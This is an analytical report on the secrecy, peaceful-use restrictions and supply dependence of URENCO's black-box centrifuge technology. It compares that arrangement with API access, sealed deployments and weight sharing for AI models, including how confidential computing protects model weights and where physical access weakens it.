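Old thefts are more likely to have been discovered than recent ones. Khan's became public a little over three years after he left, and the full extent of the Iraqi theft took between five and ten years to emerge. Eunice has been running for 16 years. If someone had stolen the design in its first few years and used it to build a large plant, there is a fair chance that unusual purchases, a defector or the plant itself would have revealed the theft by now. A theft in the past five years, or one whose buyer had not yet built anything, could easily have gone unnoticed.

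### Is the technology safer now?

Hibbs and Rengifo call the current protection of the technology "relatively robust". They say the Almelo governments have shared a common system for protecting data since at least the mid-1990s, with support from their counterintelligence and police services. Writing while URENCO was for sale, they thought new shareholders were extremely unlikely to gain access to the technology. The private German shareholders had never challenged the governments' authority over it.

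In their 2014 study, Bannink and his colleagues warned that privatisation could make URENCO even less transparent and help its technology spread to weapons programmes. The sale did not happen, so their warning has not been tested. The Iraqi case gives it some support, because the thieves had worked for a private shareholder. Secrets can leak through a shareholder that has no legal right to them if its current or former employees can get into the office where the drawings are kept.

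That theft also gives reason to doubt that reform prevents leaks, because it began six years after the Khan affair became public, when the partners had had time to tighten their rules. Hibbs and Rengifo could reply that the common system dates from later, and nobody has publicly documented a comparable theft since. But they describe the system's procedures without citing any outside test of them.

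Bannink adds that theft has become easier because a cubic metre of documents now fits on a USB stick. Copying is indeed easier, and ETC's engineers presumably need digital files to do their work. But manufacturing is still a barrier, because whoever received the files would have to find the materials, the machine tools and people able to use them, as Pakistan did through Khan's European contacts.

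He also objects that secrecy prevents parliaments from checking how well governments protect the technology. The Khan affair supports his objection, because Dutch members of parliament received a censored report in 1980 and could not learn for a quarter of a century what officials had known when writing it.

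## What limits on use and what dependence came with the machines?

The agreements that brought European centrifuges to the United States limit what the American government may do with the uranium those machines enrich. The government won't use uranium from URENCO's plant in Eunice, New Mexico, to help maintain its nuclear weapons, so it plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on separate enrichment plants. Britain helped found URENCO on much looser terms, and has now asked the company to help it make submarine fuel. URENCO and Orano depend on ETC for new machines at all their enrichment plants.

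### Tritium for warheads

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes American nuclear warheads more powerful. It decays by about 5.5% a year, so the government has to keep replacing it. The Department of Energy shut down its last tritium reactor in 1988 and for a decade recycled the gas from dismantled warheads. *Department of Energy* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the method that followed. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, makes tritium in two of its ordinary power reactors, up from one in 2014.

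Reactors contain rods that control the heat by absorbing surplus neutrons, and most American reactors use boron in them. At its Watts Bar power station, TVA replaces some of the boron rods with rods containing lithium, which produces tritium when it absorbs neutrons. TVA removes the rods after about 18 months, and a government site in South Carolina extracts the tritium. The uranium fuel supplies the neutrons, but none of it goes into a warhead.

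TVA also had a contract with URENCO for enrichment at Eunice, to fuel its Watts Bar and Sequoyah stations. Edward Markey, a member of Congress, asked the Congressional Research Service whether a reactor making tritium for weapons could burn that uranium. Garvey (2012) replied in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, a legal memorandum dated 21 May 2012.

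### How far the peaceful-use clause reaches

Article III of the Washington Agreement lists things that "shall only be used for peaceful, non-explosive purposes". They include:

- the centrifuge technology and equipment, and the plant itself;
- any special nuclear material made with the technology;
- any special nuclear material made with that material.

The agreement gives plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as examples of special nuclear material. That covers enriched uranium from Eunice and the plutonium that forms when a reactor burns it. Tritium doesn't appear to be special nuclear material, so the treaty doesn't clearly settle the matter.

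On the broad reading, TVA may not use URENCO's uranium to make tritium. The clause requires that the uranium "only" be used peacefully, and a reactor that makes tritium for warheads is using its fuel partly for weapons, even though it mainly generates electricity. Tritium isn't on the list, but the restriction still applies because the fuel is.

On the narrow reading, the governments extended the restriction only as far as the last item on the list, special nuclear material made from URENCO's uranium. They wanted to block the two direct routes to a bomb, highly enriched uranium from the centrifuges and plutonium from the spent fuel. Tritium, like electricity, is a different kind of product and falls outside the clause. URENCO briefly made a similar argument in May 2008 to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads.

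Garvey gives two objections to the broad reading, under which the restriction follows the uranium into every later use. That reading would make the separate item on second-generation material redundant, and lawyers try to avoid readings that make words redundant. It might also prevent a power station that burns URENCO's uranium from supplying electricity to a military base.

Neither objection is decisive. A station that burns the uranium only for electricity has used it peacefully, but its spent fuel contains plutonium that someone could later extract for a bomb. The item on second-generation material makes clear that the restriction covers this plutonium, so the item has a purpose even on the broad reading. The military base takes whatever power the grid provides, whereas TVA installs lithium rods specifically to supply warheads. The clause could cover deliberate military use without covering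 every remote military use.

The main objection to the narrow reading is that the American government has never acted on it. American courts give "great weight" to the government's interpretation of its own agreements, and under international law a party's later practice can help show what a treaty means. Garvey doesn't choose between the readings, and he warns that the department's legal analysis may be secret and could change the answer.

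In 2011 an NNSA official gave the research service a further reason, citing the American nuclear cooperation agreement with Euratom, which forbids "any military purpose". Garvey doubts that this agreement applies to Eunice. It covers equipment transferred between the parties, but defines equipment as complete reactors plus anything else that both sides designate, and no published list adds centrifuges. The agreement still offers some support for the broad reading, because its negotiators recorded that supplying a military base from a general power network counts as peaceful. They would hardly have needed to do so if such restrictions applied only to nuclear material.

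Governments can write clearer limits on use than those in the Washington and Paris Agreements. The American agreement with Australia on laser enrichment covers any material produced through the use of the technology and forbids all military use. GAO concluded in 2014 that this agreement probably rules out making tritium for weapons, and found that the other two don't mention the subject.

### Why the Department of Energy refuses the uranium

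The department bases its refusal on policy as well as law. According to the Department of Energy's *Tritium And Enriched Uranium Management Plan Through 2060* (2015), both American non-proliferation policy and international agreements require that weapons material come from resources, technology and equipment free of peaceful-use restrictions. Uranium free of such foreign restrictions is called unobligated. The rule covers mining, conversion, enrichment and fuel manufacture, and every fuel core in a reactor making tritium must consist entirely of uranium that meets it.

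The department applies a similar rule to some uranium with no foreign connection. In the 1990s the United States declared about 175 tonnes of its own highly enriched uranium surplus to defence needs and intended never to return it to military use. The department won't use fuel made from that stock to produce tritium either, although no treaty prevents it. The department's refusal would therefore probably continue even if the narrow reading of the Washington Agreement were correct.

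The policy protects restrictions that the United States imposes on others. Officials told GAO that using URENCO's uranium could set a precedent for countries that buy low-enriched uranium and want to use it for military purposes. They also worried that other countries might use uranium that is subject to American restrictions to make tritium. If the United States interpreted its obligations to Europe narrowly, it would have a harder time holding its own customers to a broad interpretation of theirs.

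A 1998 review by several government agencies had favoured unobligated fuel to keep military and civilian work separate. It assumed that American plants would keep producing enough. USEC closed the last of those plants, at Paducah in Kentucky, in 2013. GAO recommended a new review in 2014, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. The restriction was still in place in August 2026.

The department can sometimes get around the rule through a practice called flag swapping. Equal batches of the same type of uranium are interchangeable, so it can swap an obligated batch for an unobligated one in the official records without moving either. In principle, this could let the department use uranium from Eunice for tritium if another holder took on the obligation. But a swap only transfers the obligation, so it can't increase the total supply of unobligated enriched uranium, which no American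 plant now produces.

### Rebuilding an American centrifuge industry

The government is therefore using up old stocks. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) estimates that the low-enriched uranium for tritium will last until the early 2040s, and the highly enriched uranium for the Navy's reactors until the 2050s. NNSA expects to need 500,000 SWU a year for tritium by the early 2040s and another 1.2 million a year for naval fuel by the 2050s. Together, that is about 40% of what Eunice can already produce.

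NNSA estimates that meeting these needs will cost about $36.8 billion through 2052 and $140 billion through 2105. The longer estimate includes centrifuges, plants, decades of operation and dismantling. It is preliminary and assumes that the main plant would use only the more expensive of two American designs.

By comparison, 500,000 SWU a year for tritium would cost about $100 million a year at the current spot price of $200 per SWU, or $6.5 billion over the 65 years from 2040. But buying this enrichment from URENCO would not let NNSA cancel its programme, because naval fuel accounts for about 70% of the planned work. Even on the narrow reading, enriched uranium from Eunice may be used only for peaceful purposes, and warship fuel is hard to describe as peaceful. The legal dispute over tritium therefore affects less than a third of the defence requirement.

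NNSA is supporting two centrifuge designs in case one fails. The table gives its plans as GAO describes them.

| Part of the plan | Site | Current state | Planned capacity and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large centrifuge, about 12 metres tall | Piketon, Ohio | 16 machines running for civil fuel | One or two defence cascades of 120 machines, each 50,000 SWU a year; production from 2030 |
| Small centrifuge, closer to the usual industrial type | Pilot plant at Erwin, Tennessee | Laboratory tests at Oak Ridge | 50,000 SWU a year; limited operation from 2035, highly enriched uranium from about 2049 |
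| Production plant using either or both designs | Piketon, a new site, or both | NNSA still planning the purchase | About 1.5 million SWU a year in the 2050s |

At 50,000 SWU for every 120 machines, a production plant using only large centrifuges would need about 3,600 of them. Centrus, USEC's successor, has 16, and their output doesn't qualify for defence use because their rotors contain carbon fibre that carries a peaceful-use restriction. Centrus chose the fibre because it was cheaper, and says it has since found an American-owned supplier. In February 2026 no centrifuge operating in the United States was made entirely of American components. A single foreign part can therefore make the uranium obligated, even if the centrifuge is an American design.

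Reliability is also uncertain. An earlier version of the large centrifuge had problems when 120 machines ran in a 2015 demonstration. Centrus blames a part it has since corrected, and says none of its 16 current machines has needed repair. The small centrifuge has not yet run outside a laboratory.

In December 2024 NNSA asked which companies were interested in deploying the large centrifuge to make unobligated uranium. In September 2025 it gave BWXT, a nuclear services company, a $1.5 billion contract to license, build and run the small-centrifuge pilot plant. In April 2026 it was evaluating one company's proposal for the large centrifuge and expected to award a contract before the end of the year.

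A separate $900 million award to Centrus is for civil fuel. Centrus Energy's *Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award* (2026) announced the final contract on 1 July. It pays for capacity to make high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235 and is meant for new types of reactor. The Department of Energy may also buy up to $170 million of HALEU, according to Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus’s HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026). The award could still help the defence programme indirectly, because Centrus is expanding the factory that makes its centrifuges.

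The department awarded the same amount to Orano for its plant at Oak Ridge, and to General Matter, another American company, for HALEU. The government is paying both for American centrifuges and for a plant that will use ETC's black boxes. This is reasonable for civil fuel, where the government needs more capacity soon and the origin of the machines matters less. But Orano's uranium would be as unsuitable as URENCO's for tritium production or naval fuel.

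### What the United States gained

The United States got a working enrichment plant at Eunice, which is still the country's only commercial one and supplies about a third of the enrichment its power reactors need. American companies imported 81% of the enrichment they bought in 2024, and Russia supplied about 20% of the total. A ban on Russian enriched uranium took effect in August 2024, and the waivers that still allow some imports expire at the end of 2027, so domestic capacity is becoming more valuable.

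In June 2026 URENCO announced a new plant at the site that would raise production by nearly 50%. Together with the expansion already under way, it should bring capacity to roughly 7 million SWU a year by 2036. That expansion alone adds 700,000 SWU in about two years, more than the 500,000 that NNSA expects to need for tritium in the early 2040s. URENCO can expand this fast partly because its machines have run in European plants for decades, while the American programme must first prove that its own machines last.

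The United States came to depend on foreign enrichment before Eunice opened in 2010, so the black-box arrangement did not cause that dependence. American plants made more than 90% of the enriched uranium that the country's reactors used in 1993 but only 15% in 2008, according to GAO. USEC's diffusion plants used too much electricity to compete with centrifuges abroad. Competition from Eunice probably hurt USEC in its last years, but the company was already losing to imports.

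The peaceful-use clause mattered when USEC's last enrichment plant closed, because the plant at Eunice could replace it for power stations but not for the weapons programme. The clause took away nothing the United States had. USEC could have kept making unobligated uranium if it had stayed in business.

### Britain's request for submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026 URENCO announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish a fuel cycle for defence reactors. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, Britain seems to be worried about its supply from the United States. Britain made its own highly enriched uranium at Capenhurst until 1962 and has since relied on American deliveries under a 1958 defence agreement. The United States stopped producing the material in 1992 and is using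 up its stock. Both countries therefore need new enrichment for their submarines, but only Britain can ask URENCO to help.

The treaties leave Britain several openings:

- **Weapons uranium.** The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint enterprises to make weapons-grade uranium for weapons. It doesn't forbid highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors.
- **Plants outside URENCO.** The treaty bars the three governments from using the centrifuge commercially outside their partnership. A government plant making fuel for its own navy would not be commercial.
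- **Help for weapons programmes.** The ban on using the shared technology to help a country acquire nuclear weapons protects against new nuclear states. Britain already had nuclear weapons in 1970.
- **The Treaty of Cardiff.** Its restrictions on using the technology outside the partnership are also commercial, and its specific ban on making weapons-grade uranium for weapons applies only to France.

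The International Panel on Fissile Materials considers a separate plant the most practical option for military production. Such production inside Capenhurst would conflict with URENCO's civil purpose, and the partners would be unlikely to approve it. A separate plant could also avoid the safeguards that the Treaty of Almelo requires at URENCO's own sites. The British request concerns reactor fuel, but in the panel's view the treaty alone would not prevent Britain from using the technology for weapons at a separate plant.

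The table compares Britain's position with those of France and the United States.

| | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Founder of URENCO | Joined ETC in 2006 | Host without a vote |
| Where the limit applies | URENCO's enterprises | Any French plant with ETC's machines | Eunice and later plants with ETC's machines, and all their uranium |
| What it forbids | Weapons-grade uranium for weapons | Weapons-grade uranium for weapons, and enrichment above the low-enriched range | Anything except peaceful, non-explosive use |
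| Fuel for naval reactors | Possible in a separate national plant | Possible with low-enriched uranium | The government treats it as forbidden |

The difference comes from who set the terms. Britain negotiated the Treaty of Almelo as one of three owners, and already had nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament on 29 June that when URENCO began, Britain had reserved the possibility of using the company's technology for national defence. The panel couldn't establish whether anyone recorded this at the time, but the treaty's wording doesn't rule out such use. The United States was receiving other countries' technology. Those countries attached their restriction to the machines and to any uranium enriched in them, so it applies whoever runs the plant.

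In practice, Britain still needs its partners. The panel finds no explicit power for either treaty committee to refuse centrifuges to a member, although the European Commission understood in 2004 that new supply contracts needed a committee's consent. The Commission was considering commercial plants, so its view may not apply to a British defence plant. Any partner that objected could also instruct its representatives in ETC's corporate bodies to vote against the supply. The 2004 competition terms let ETC's executives approve ordinary contracts, but they cover sales to URENCO and Orano, not to a British defence plant. The Treaty of Cardiff's supply guarantee doesn't cover a military plant either.

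A veto of the British plan looks unlikely. The Dutch minister wrote that URENCO was obliged to cooperate and that the plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. Germany had made no public statement when the panel published its analysis in July. The panel thinks France is extremely unlikely to object, because Georges Besse II already supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors.

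This last point is awkward for the Dutch government, which assured parliament in 2006 that the French plant's licence kept enrichment too low for naval reactors. If the panel is right, that assurance didn't hold. France would not be breaking the treaty, which forbids weapons uranium but not naval fuel. The case shows that a licence limit can matter less than the treaty text.

The British plan raises a further difficulty because British submarines, unlike French ones, use weapons-grade uranium. Britain has observed a voluntary moratorium on making uranium and plutonium for weapons. To keep that commitment credible, it would have to show that none of the new submarine fuel was going into warheads. The United States will face the same difficulty when it resumes production for its own navy.

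### One manufacturer for every plant

France has no alternative to ETC. Georges Besse II is its only enrichment plant, and France abandoned its own centrifuge research in 1978. French power stations and, by the panel's account, the French navy depend on machines that French engineers may not open. Unlike the United States, which has refused to let its defence programme depend on foreign centrifuges, France has accepted such dependence, but it holds half of ETC's shares and a veto over who else receives the technology.

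If supply were interrupted, the plant would keep working, because centrifuges often run for decades, but its capacity would fall slowly as machines failed. URENCO has faced this kind of decline at Capenhurst. Urenco's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026) mention a refurbishment programme that is restoring large cascades in two plants to their original capacity. An operator that may not study its centrifuges could hardly do such refurbishment without the manufacturer's help.

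Expansion, however, requires new machines at once, and ETC's customers all want to expand. URENCO plans to add 4.6 million SWU of yearly capacity worldwide by 2036. Orano's 30% expansion at Tricastin would add about 2.3 million, and its Oak Ridge plant 7.4 million. Together these projects would add about 14.3 million SWU to the two companies' current 24.7 million. URENCO's planned HALEU line at Capenhurst and any British military plant would add to that total.

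So far ETC appears to be keeping up. In the first half of 2026 URENCO finished a new centrifuge hall at Almelo and installed the first new machines in an existing plant at Gronau, and its expansion at Eunice was ahead of schedule. But these are modest projects. If ETC had to equip all 14.3 million SWU over ten years, it would have to supply an average of 1.4 million SWU a year, about four times the current rate of installation at Eunice. The required rate would be lower because some of that capacity is already running, and lower still if Orano builds Oak Ridge more slowly. Supply will probably get harder in the early 2030s, when Oak Ridge, the second expansion at Eunice and the HALEU line would all need machines.

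URENCO gives no figure for ETC's output, so it isn't clear whether the factories could meet that demand. If they couldn't, the treaties offer little guidance on who should wait. The Treaty of Cardiff doesn't rank URENCO's and Orano's entitlements to machines. Its rule against discrimination refers only to customers and plants in the four member countries, so it may not protect deliveries to New Mexico or Tennessee.

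ETC could enlarge its factories, but the 2004 competition terms still let either owner's directors reject a contract for the other that would require a large investment in those factories. The Commission thought this would seldom matter, but at the time the two companies had one large French plant to build and one American plant in prospect. URENCO's directors could now have to decide whether ETC should expand to equip Orano's plant in Tennessee, which would compete with URENCO's own in New Mexico. Orano's directors could likewise reject an expansion for URENCO, so each side has a reason to approve the other's orders. The American government has committed $900 million to the Tennessee plant but has no vote on whether ETC expands to equip it.

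## Which form of AI access does a black-box plant resemble?

A black-box plant most resembles a sealed deployment, where a partner runs an AI model on computers in its own country but can't access the weights. API-only access corresponds to a power company sending uranium to an enrichment plant abroad and getting it back enriched. Sharing centrifuge designs corresponds to sharing weights.

### Three levels of access

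URENCO's enrichment customers and API customers both pay for work done on someone else's machine. Neither needs to know how the machine works, and the supplier can refuse the next order. Enrichment customers are better protected against a refusal because they can store fuel, whereas API customers keep the answers they have already received but can't ask anything new.

The operator of a black-box plant is more independent than a customer with API-only access. Orano decides how much uranium to feed the cascades at Tricastin and how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails, without asking ETC. An organisation with a sealed deployment can likewise decide who uses the model, for what, and with which documents. Both can measure how well the supplier's technology performs but may not look inside it, and both need the supplier for the next generation.

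At Tricastin, Orano is a customer running the supplier's centrifuges, like a ministry with a sealed server in its own building. At Eunice, URENCO owns and runs the plant and sells to American utilities. The closest AI equivalent to Eunice is a data centre that the supplier runs on the customer's territory. The host country's laws apply there and its regulator can inspect the site, but the host doesn't operate the model.

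A partner with the designs can continue alone, though not quickly. Iraq started its secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987, according to *The Gas Centrifuge and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* in Physics Today. Even with stolen designs and the German engineers' help, it took about three and a half years to build and test a modified version of an old URENCO design. The test came just before the war of January 1991.

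Model weights are useful much sooner than a centrifuge drawing, because anyone who has them and enough suitable chips can run the model almost at once. They can also make as many copies as they like. But the holder learns less from weights than from a drawing. An engineer can learn from a centrifuge drawing why the rotor stays stable, and then improve it. The weights don't show how the developer trained the model, so their holder can adapt it but can't necessarily build its successor.

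| | Buying enrichment abroad / API-only access | Black-box plant / sealed deployment | Sharing designs / sharing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it offline? | No. Stored fuel lasts for a time, but an API stops with the connection | Yes, though a sealed model may need its key renewed | Yes |
| Adapt it? | Only the order: the enrichment level, or the wording of the request | Only the settings: feed and tails, or the user's own documents and instructions | Yes. The partner can redesign the centrifuge or retrain the model |
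| Inspect it? | Only the product | Performance, but not the inside | Fully, though nobody can yet explain everything that weights do |
| Keep it after a quarrel? | Only what the supplier has already delivered | Centrifuges keep running and slowly fail. A sealed model runs until its key expires or the computer needs the supplier | Yes. The supplier can't take it back |
| What must the partner take on trust? | That supply will continue, and that an AI supplier won't misuse the requests it receives | That repairs and new versions will come, and that the sealed part has no hidden faults or functions | That the other partners keep the secret, and that a model has no hidden behaviour from its training |

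Even with full sharing, an AI partner can inspect less than a centrifuge partner and has to take more on trust. A state with the designs can take a centrifuge apart and understand every component, whereas a state with a model's weights can test the model as much as it likes but can't understand each part by reading the weights.

### How a sealed deployment works

ETC's secrets are behind a steel casing, and copying what is inside takes years. A computer's administrator can normally read whatever is in its memory and copy it in minutes. Sealed deployments rely on confidential computing, a set of techniques for running a program on a machine whose owner can't see into it. Suppose a joint AI project wants a ministry in a member state to run its model:

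1. **Encryption.** The project encrypts the weights before sending them and keeps the key.
2. **Protected memory.** The ministry's computer sets up a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor shuts off from the operating system and the administrators. The graphics processors, which do most of the calculation, need the same protection.
3. **Fingerprint.** The hardware calculates a short code from the software in that area, which changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the code with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
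4. **Remote attestation.** The computer sends the signed fingerprint to the project, which checks that the chip is genuine and that the software is a version it has approved.
5. **Release of the key.** The project then sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can use. The computer decrypts the weights there and nowhere else.
6. **Use.** The ministry's staff send requests to the protected area and receive answers, much as they would through an API.

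Attestation matters as much as encryption, because if the ministry could load its own software into the protected area, that software could write the weights to a disk.

The partner could benefit from attestation too. If the fingerprint also covered the weights, members of a joint project could compare fingerprints to confirm that they had all received the same model. The Treaty of Cardiff forbids ETC to discriminate between customers, but Orano can't look inside URENCO's machines to check whether ETC complies.

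An air-gapped site, meaning one with no outside connection, complicates the fourth and fifth steps because the computer can't contact the project. The supplier could install a checking device on site or send someone with a key. After a quarrel, a permanent key would leave the partner with a working model, while a key that needs monthly renewal would let the supplier end the deployment by not renewing it. ETC has no equivalent way to shut down a centrifuge plant.

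Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its weights, so a supplier may not want to allow it in a sealed deployment. Google, which sells its Gemini models in sealed deployments, suggests retrieval-augmented generation instead. Software searches the customer's documents for relevant passages and adds them to each request, without changing the weights. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) presents this as removing the need for fine-tuning. That is true when the model needs to look things up in files, but less so when it needs to learn a new skill.

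Until recently the technique looked unsuitable for large models. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, which sets out a plan for an international AI project, Brundage wrote that a production-size model didn't fit into the protected parts of the chips. Suppliers have since made progress. Google Cloud now rents out machines on which both the main processor and the graphics processor can attest that they are running in a protected environment. It advertises them for "sensitive models" and claims little loss of speed.

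### How physical possession weakens the protection

Confidential computing works best against people who can reach a machine only through its software, such as a hacker or a cloud company's administrator. A host state, however, has the machine in its own building for as long as it likes. It can measure the chips' power use and electromagnetic emissions, tamper with the connections between components, or try to extract the secret keys inside. Researchers have repeatedly defeated these protections by attaching equipment to a server, and chip makers generally exclude such physical attacks from their security guarantees.

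Suppliers add defences against tampering. Cirrascale, an American company that delivers Gemini on a Dell machine, keeps the model only in memory. If anyone breaks into the machine, it switches itself off and the model is erased, so according to the company nobody can steal it (Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026)). This should stop a thief who carries the server away or opens the case, but Cirrascale offers no test result to show that it would stop a government laboratory.

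AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes cyber-espionage organisations with 1,000 staff or more, including specialists in reading a computer's emissions. Such an organisation would normally have to get into a foreign data centre first, but if its own government hosts the sealed deployment, it can have physical access to the servers from the start.

Stealing a model's weights would also gain a thief more than opening a centrifuge would. Copying a two-terabyte file of weights over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes, and the copy works as well as the original. The thief then needs only chips to run the model, while someone who steals a centrifuge design still has to manufacture the machine.

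Sealing does reduce the risk of theft over the internet. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. An air-gapped deployment removes that route. Instead of theft by anyone in the world, the supplier faces the risk of theft by the host, which it knows and can bind by treaty.

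The technology can keep weights from a customer's ordinary staff, and probably from a company that risks losing a contract. It is not enough on its own against a determined state. To guard against a state, the supplier would also need the protections that surround ETC's machines, including its own technicians on site, cleared personnel and a treaty that makes opening the box a breach between governments.

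### What governments can get in 2026

Governments can now buy access at all three levels. The American government has unusually generous terms for API-style access. In September 2026 OpenAI waived its licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halved its usage charges for federal, state, local and tribal governments (OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*). It had already put a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a secure platform for the defence department's 3 million staff (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026).

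Google's sealed offer is the best documented. When Google announced the service, it was the first company to offer a leading proprietary model for use on the customer's premises, and Anthropic and OpenAI didn't support this for their latest models (TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*). The air-gapped product was already authorised for American Secret and Top Secret work. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government agencies among the early users, including the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies. Their use is a close parallel to a black-box plant abroad, since a foreign government uses an American model on its own premises.

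*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions of the service. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, but Google manages the software. In both cases Google keeps some control over either the machine or the link to it. Customers can also use an intermediary such as Cirrascale, which offers public bodies Gemini in its own data centres (Cirrascale, 2026). Its chief executive told Network World that its NVIDIA-based machines perform less well than Google's own chips, which it doesn't use.

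Customers with sealed systems also get older or smaller models. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported on 30 October that Gemini 3.5 Flash had become generally available in air-gapped form. The same month, Google brought its newer Gemini 4 Argon to its ordinary cloud (Morange, *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*). Such a gap matters more in AI than in enrichment, because a centrifuge can run for decades and still produce the same uranium, while a model that was near the best one year may be well behind the next. The right to keep a sealed model after a quarrel is therefore worth less than the right to keep a centrifuge plant, and it loses value faster.

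European governments can also use Google's services through a local company. Google relies on the French defence company Thales, S3NS and other partners to provide "sovereign" cloud services in Europe, according to LeMagIT's *Cloud « souverain »* (2026). In November Google announced that Gemini would come to its dedicated cloud for such customers (Fraga, 2026, *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros*). ETC and Orano also divide the work at Tricastin between a foreign supplier and a domestic operator, but Orano owns half of its supplier.

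Some governments go further and hold the weights themselves. Palantir, an American data company, now helps US agencies run NVIDIA's open models on isolated systems, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights (Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). Google's air-gapped platform also supports open models, including its own Gemma and models from the French company Mistral. A customer can therefore run a sealed model and one it fully controls on the same machines, while no enrichment company could do the same with a centrifuge.

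### What joint-project proposals say about members' access

Several researchers have proposed that states build powerful AI together, often under the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Most of these proposals leave the question of access open. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions several ways such a project could give access to its model, and suggests that the project could instead provide computing resources to researchers.

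The fullest answer comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he posted online in July 2025. He proposes a partnership led by the United States, with allies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and with private companies. It could give members access in two ways:

- **Central API.** Users in all member countries would query the model on the partnership's own computers. Belfield considers this better for security.
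- **Licensed holders.** The partnership would send the weights securely to approved companies or agencies in each country, which could fine-tune the model and offer their own API. Members may want this because they would like the weights themselves, and because running the model nearby is faster and more efficient.

Belfield compares the licensed holders of model weights to nuclear power stations that receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant. Inspectors watch the stations to prevent diversion, and an international AI agency would watch the licensed holders for copying and dangerous fine-tuning. The supervision is comparable, but a power station uses up its fuel and can't make more, while a licensed holder can use the weights indefinitely and copy them. Belfield's proposal is therefore closer to giving each member the centrifuge designs on a promise not to build centrifuges. A middle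 course would be a sealed deployment, in which members run the model locally but can't copy it.

Belfield's partnership would also differ from ETC in who makes decisions. He considers voting and consensus, but fears deadlock and expects the American government to be the main decision-maker, notifying or consulting the others. Allies could object or leave, and they would have some leverage because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply much of what is needed to make AI chips. Unlike France in ETC, they would have no vote. Their position would be closer to that of the United States at Eunice, except that they would also help pay for the machine. Belfield's model is the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led combat aircraft programme, which sorts partner countries into three tiers. Their contributions determine how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft.

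Brundage describes several levels of access. At the highest level, the project's most capable AI would work directly on problems of global interest. Anyone could also query it remotely, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. Weaker versions would be available more freely, as remote services, in sealed "secure-datacenters-in-a-box", or as open weights. The more control users have over a model, the weaker it would be. Google's current offerings follow the same pattern, as did Russia's sale of older centrifuge technology to China.

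*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that can't keep up with the United States and China alone. The members would train their own model so as not to depend on a foreign one. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally for members, release it openly or combine these. The blueprint assumes licensing for illustration, and allows for rights that grow with a member's contribution.

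Some of the benefits the proposal promises would need more than API-only access. Abecassis and colleagues expect companies in member countries to concentrate on post-training, the further training that turns a general model into a specialised one. Companies can do some of this through an API if the owner offers fine-tuning, but serious post-training usually requires access to the weights. If the members chose central deployment to keep the weights safe, their companies would lose part of what the governments had paid for.

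The blueprint also treats API access and licences for closed models as one strategy, "import closed models", and objects that the supplier can deny service or restrict the licence. A sealed deployment, with an air-gapped model and a lasting key, can't be cut off from abroad, but the supplier still decides what the next licence allows. Licences can limit use even when the customer has the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models rules out most military applications, according to Abecassis and colleagues, much as the Washington Agreement does for uranium from Eunice.

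None of these proposals appears to use URENCO or ETC as a model. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, Airbus, the fusion project ITER, the satellite consortium Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. Belfield compares the partnership to CERN, defence projects and commercial joint ventures, and the enrichment plant he describes ships fuel, not centrifuges. The comparison between black-box plants and sealed deployments is therefore original and needs testing on its own merits.

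### The case for and against nuclear comparisons

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both pointed to the IAEA as an example for governing AI. Belfield argues that borrowing from nuclear policy is practical because training the most advanced models takes enormous, visible and expensive facilities, and very few companies make the equipment. By his count, each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Governments could therefore monitor AI development at least as easily as enrichment. He adds that this depends on progress continuing to need ever more computing power. If better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large facilities unnecessary, the comparison would lose much of its appeal.

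*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes the opposite case. It argues that even one old nuclear bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how good it is. AI also has no equivalent to the plutonium or enriched uranium that nuclear programmes need and governments can withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers get around the controls and rivals will eventually make their own. Because AI has uses across the whole economy, the commentary recommends bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, over an inspectorate like the IAEA.

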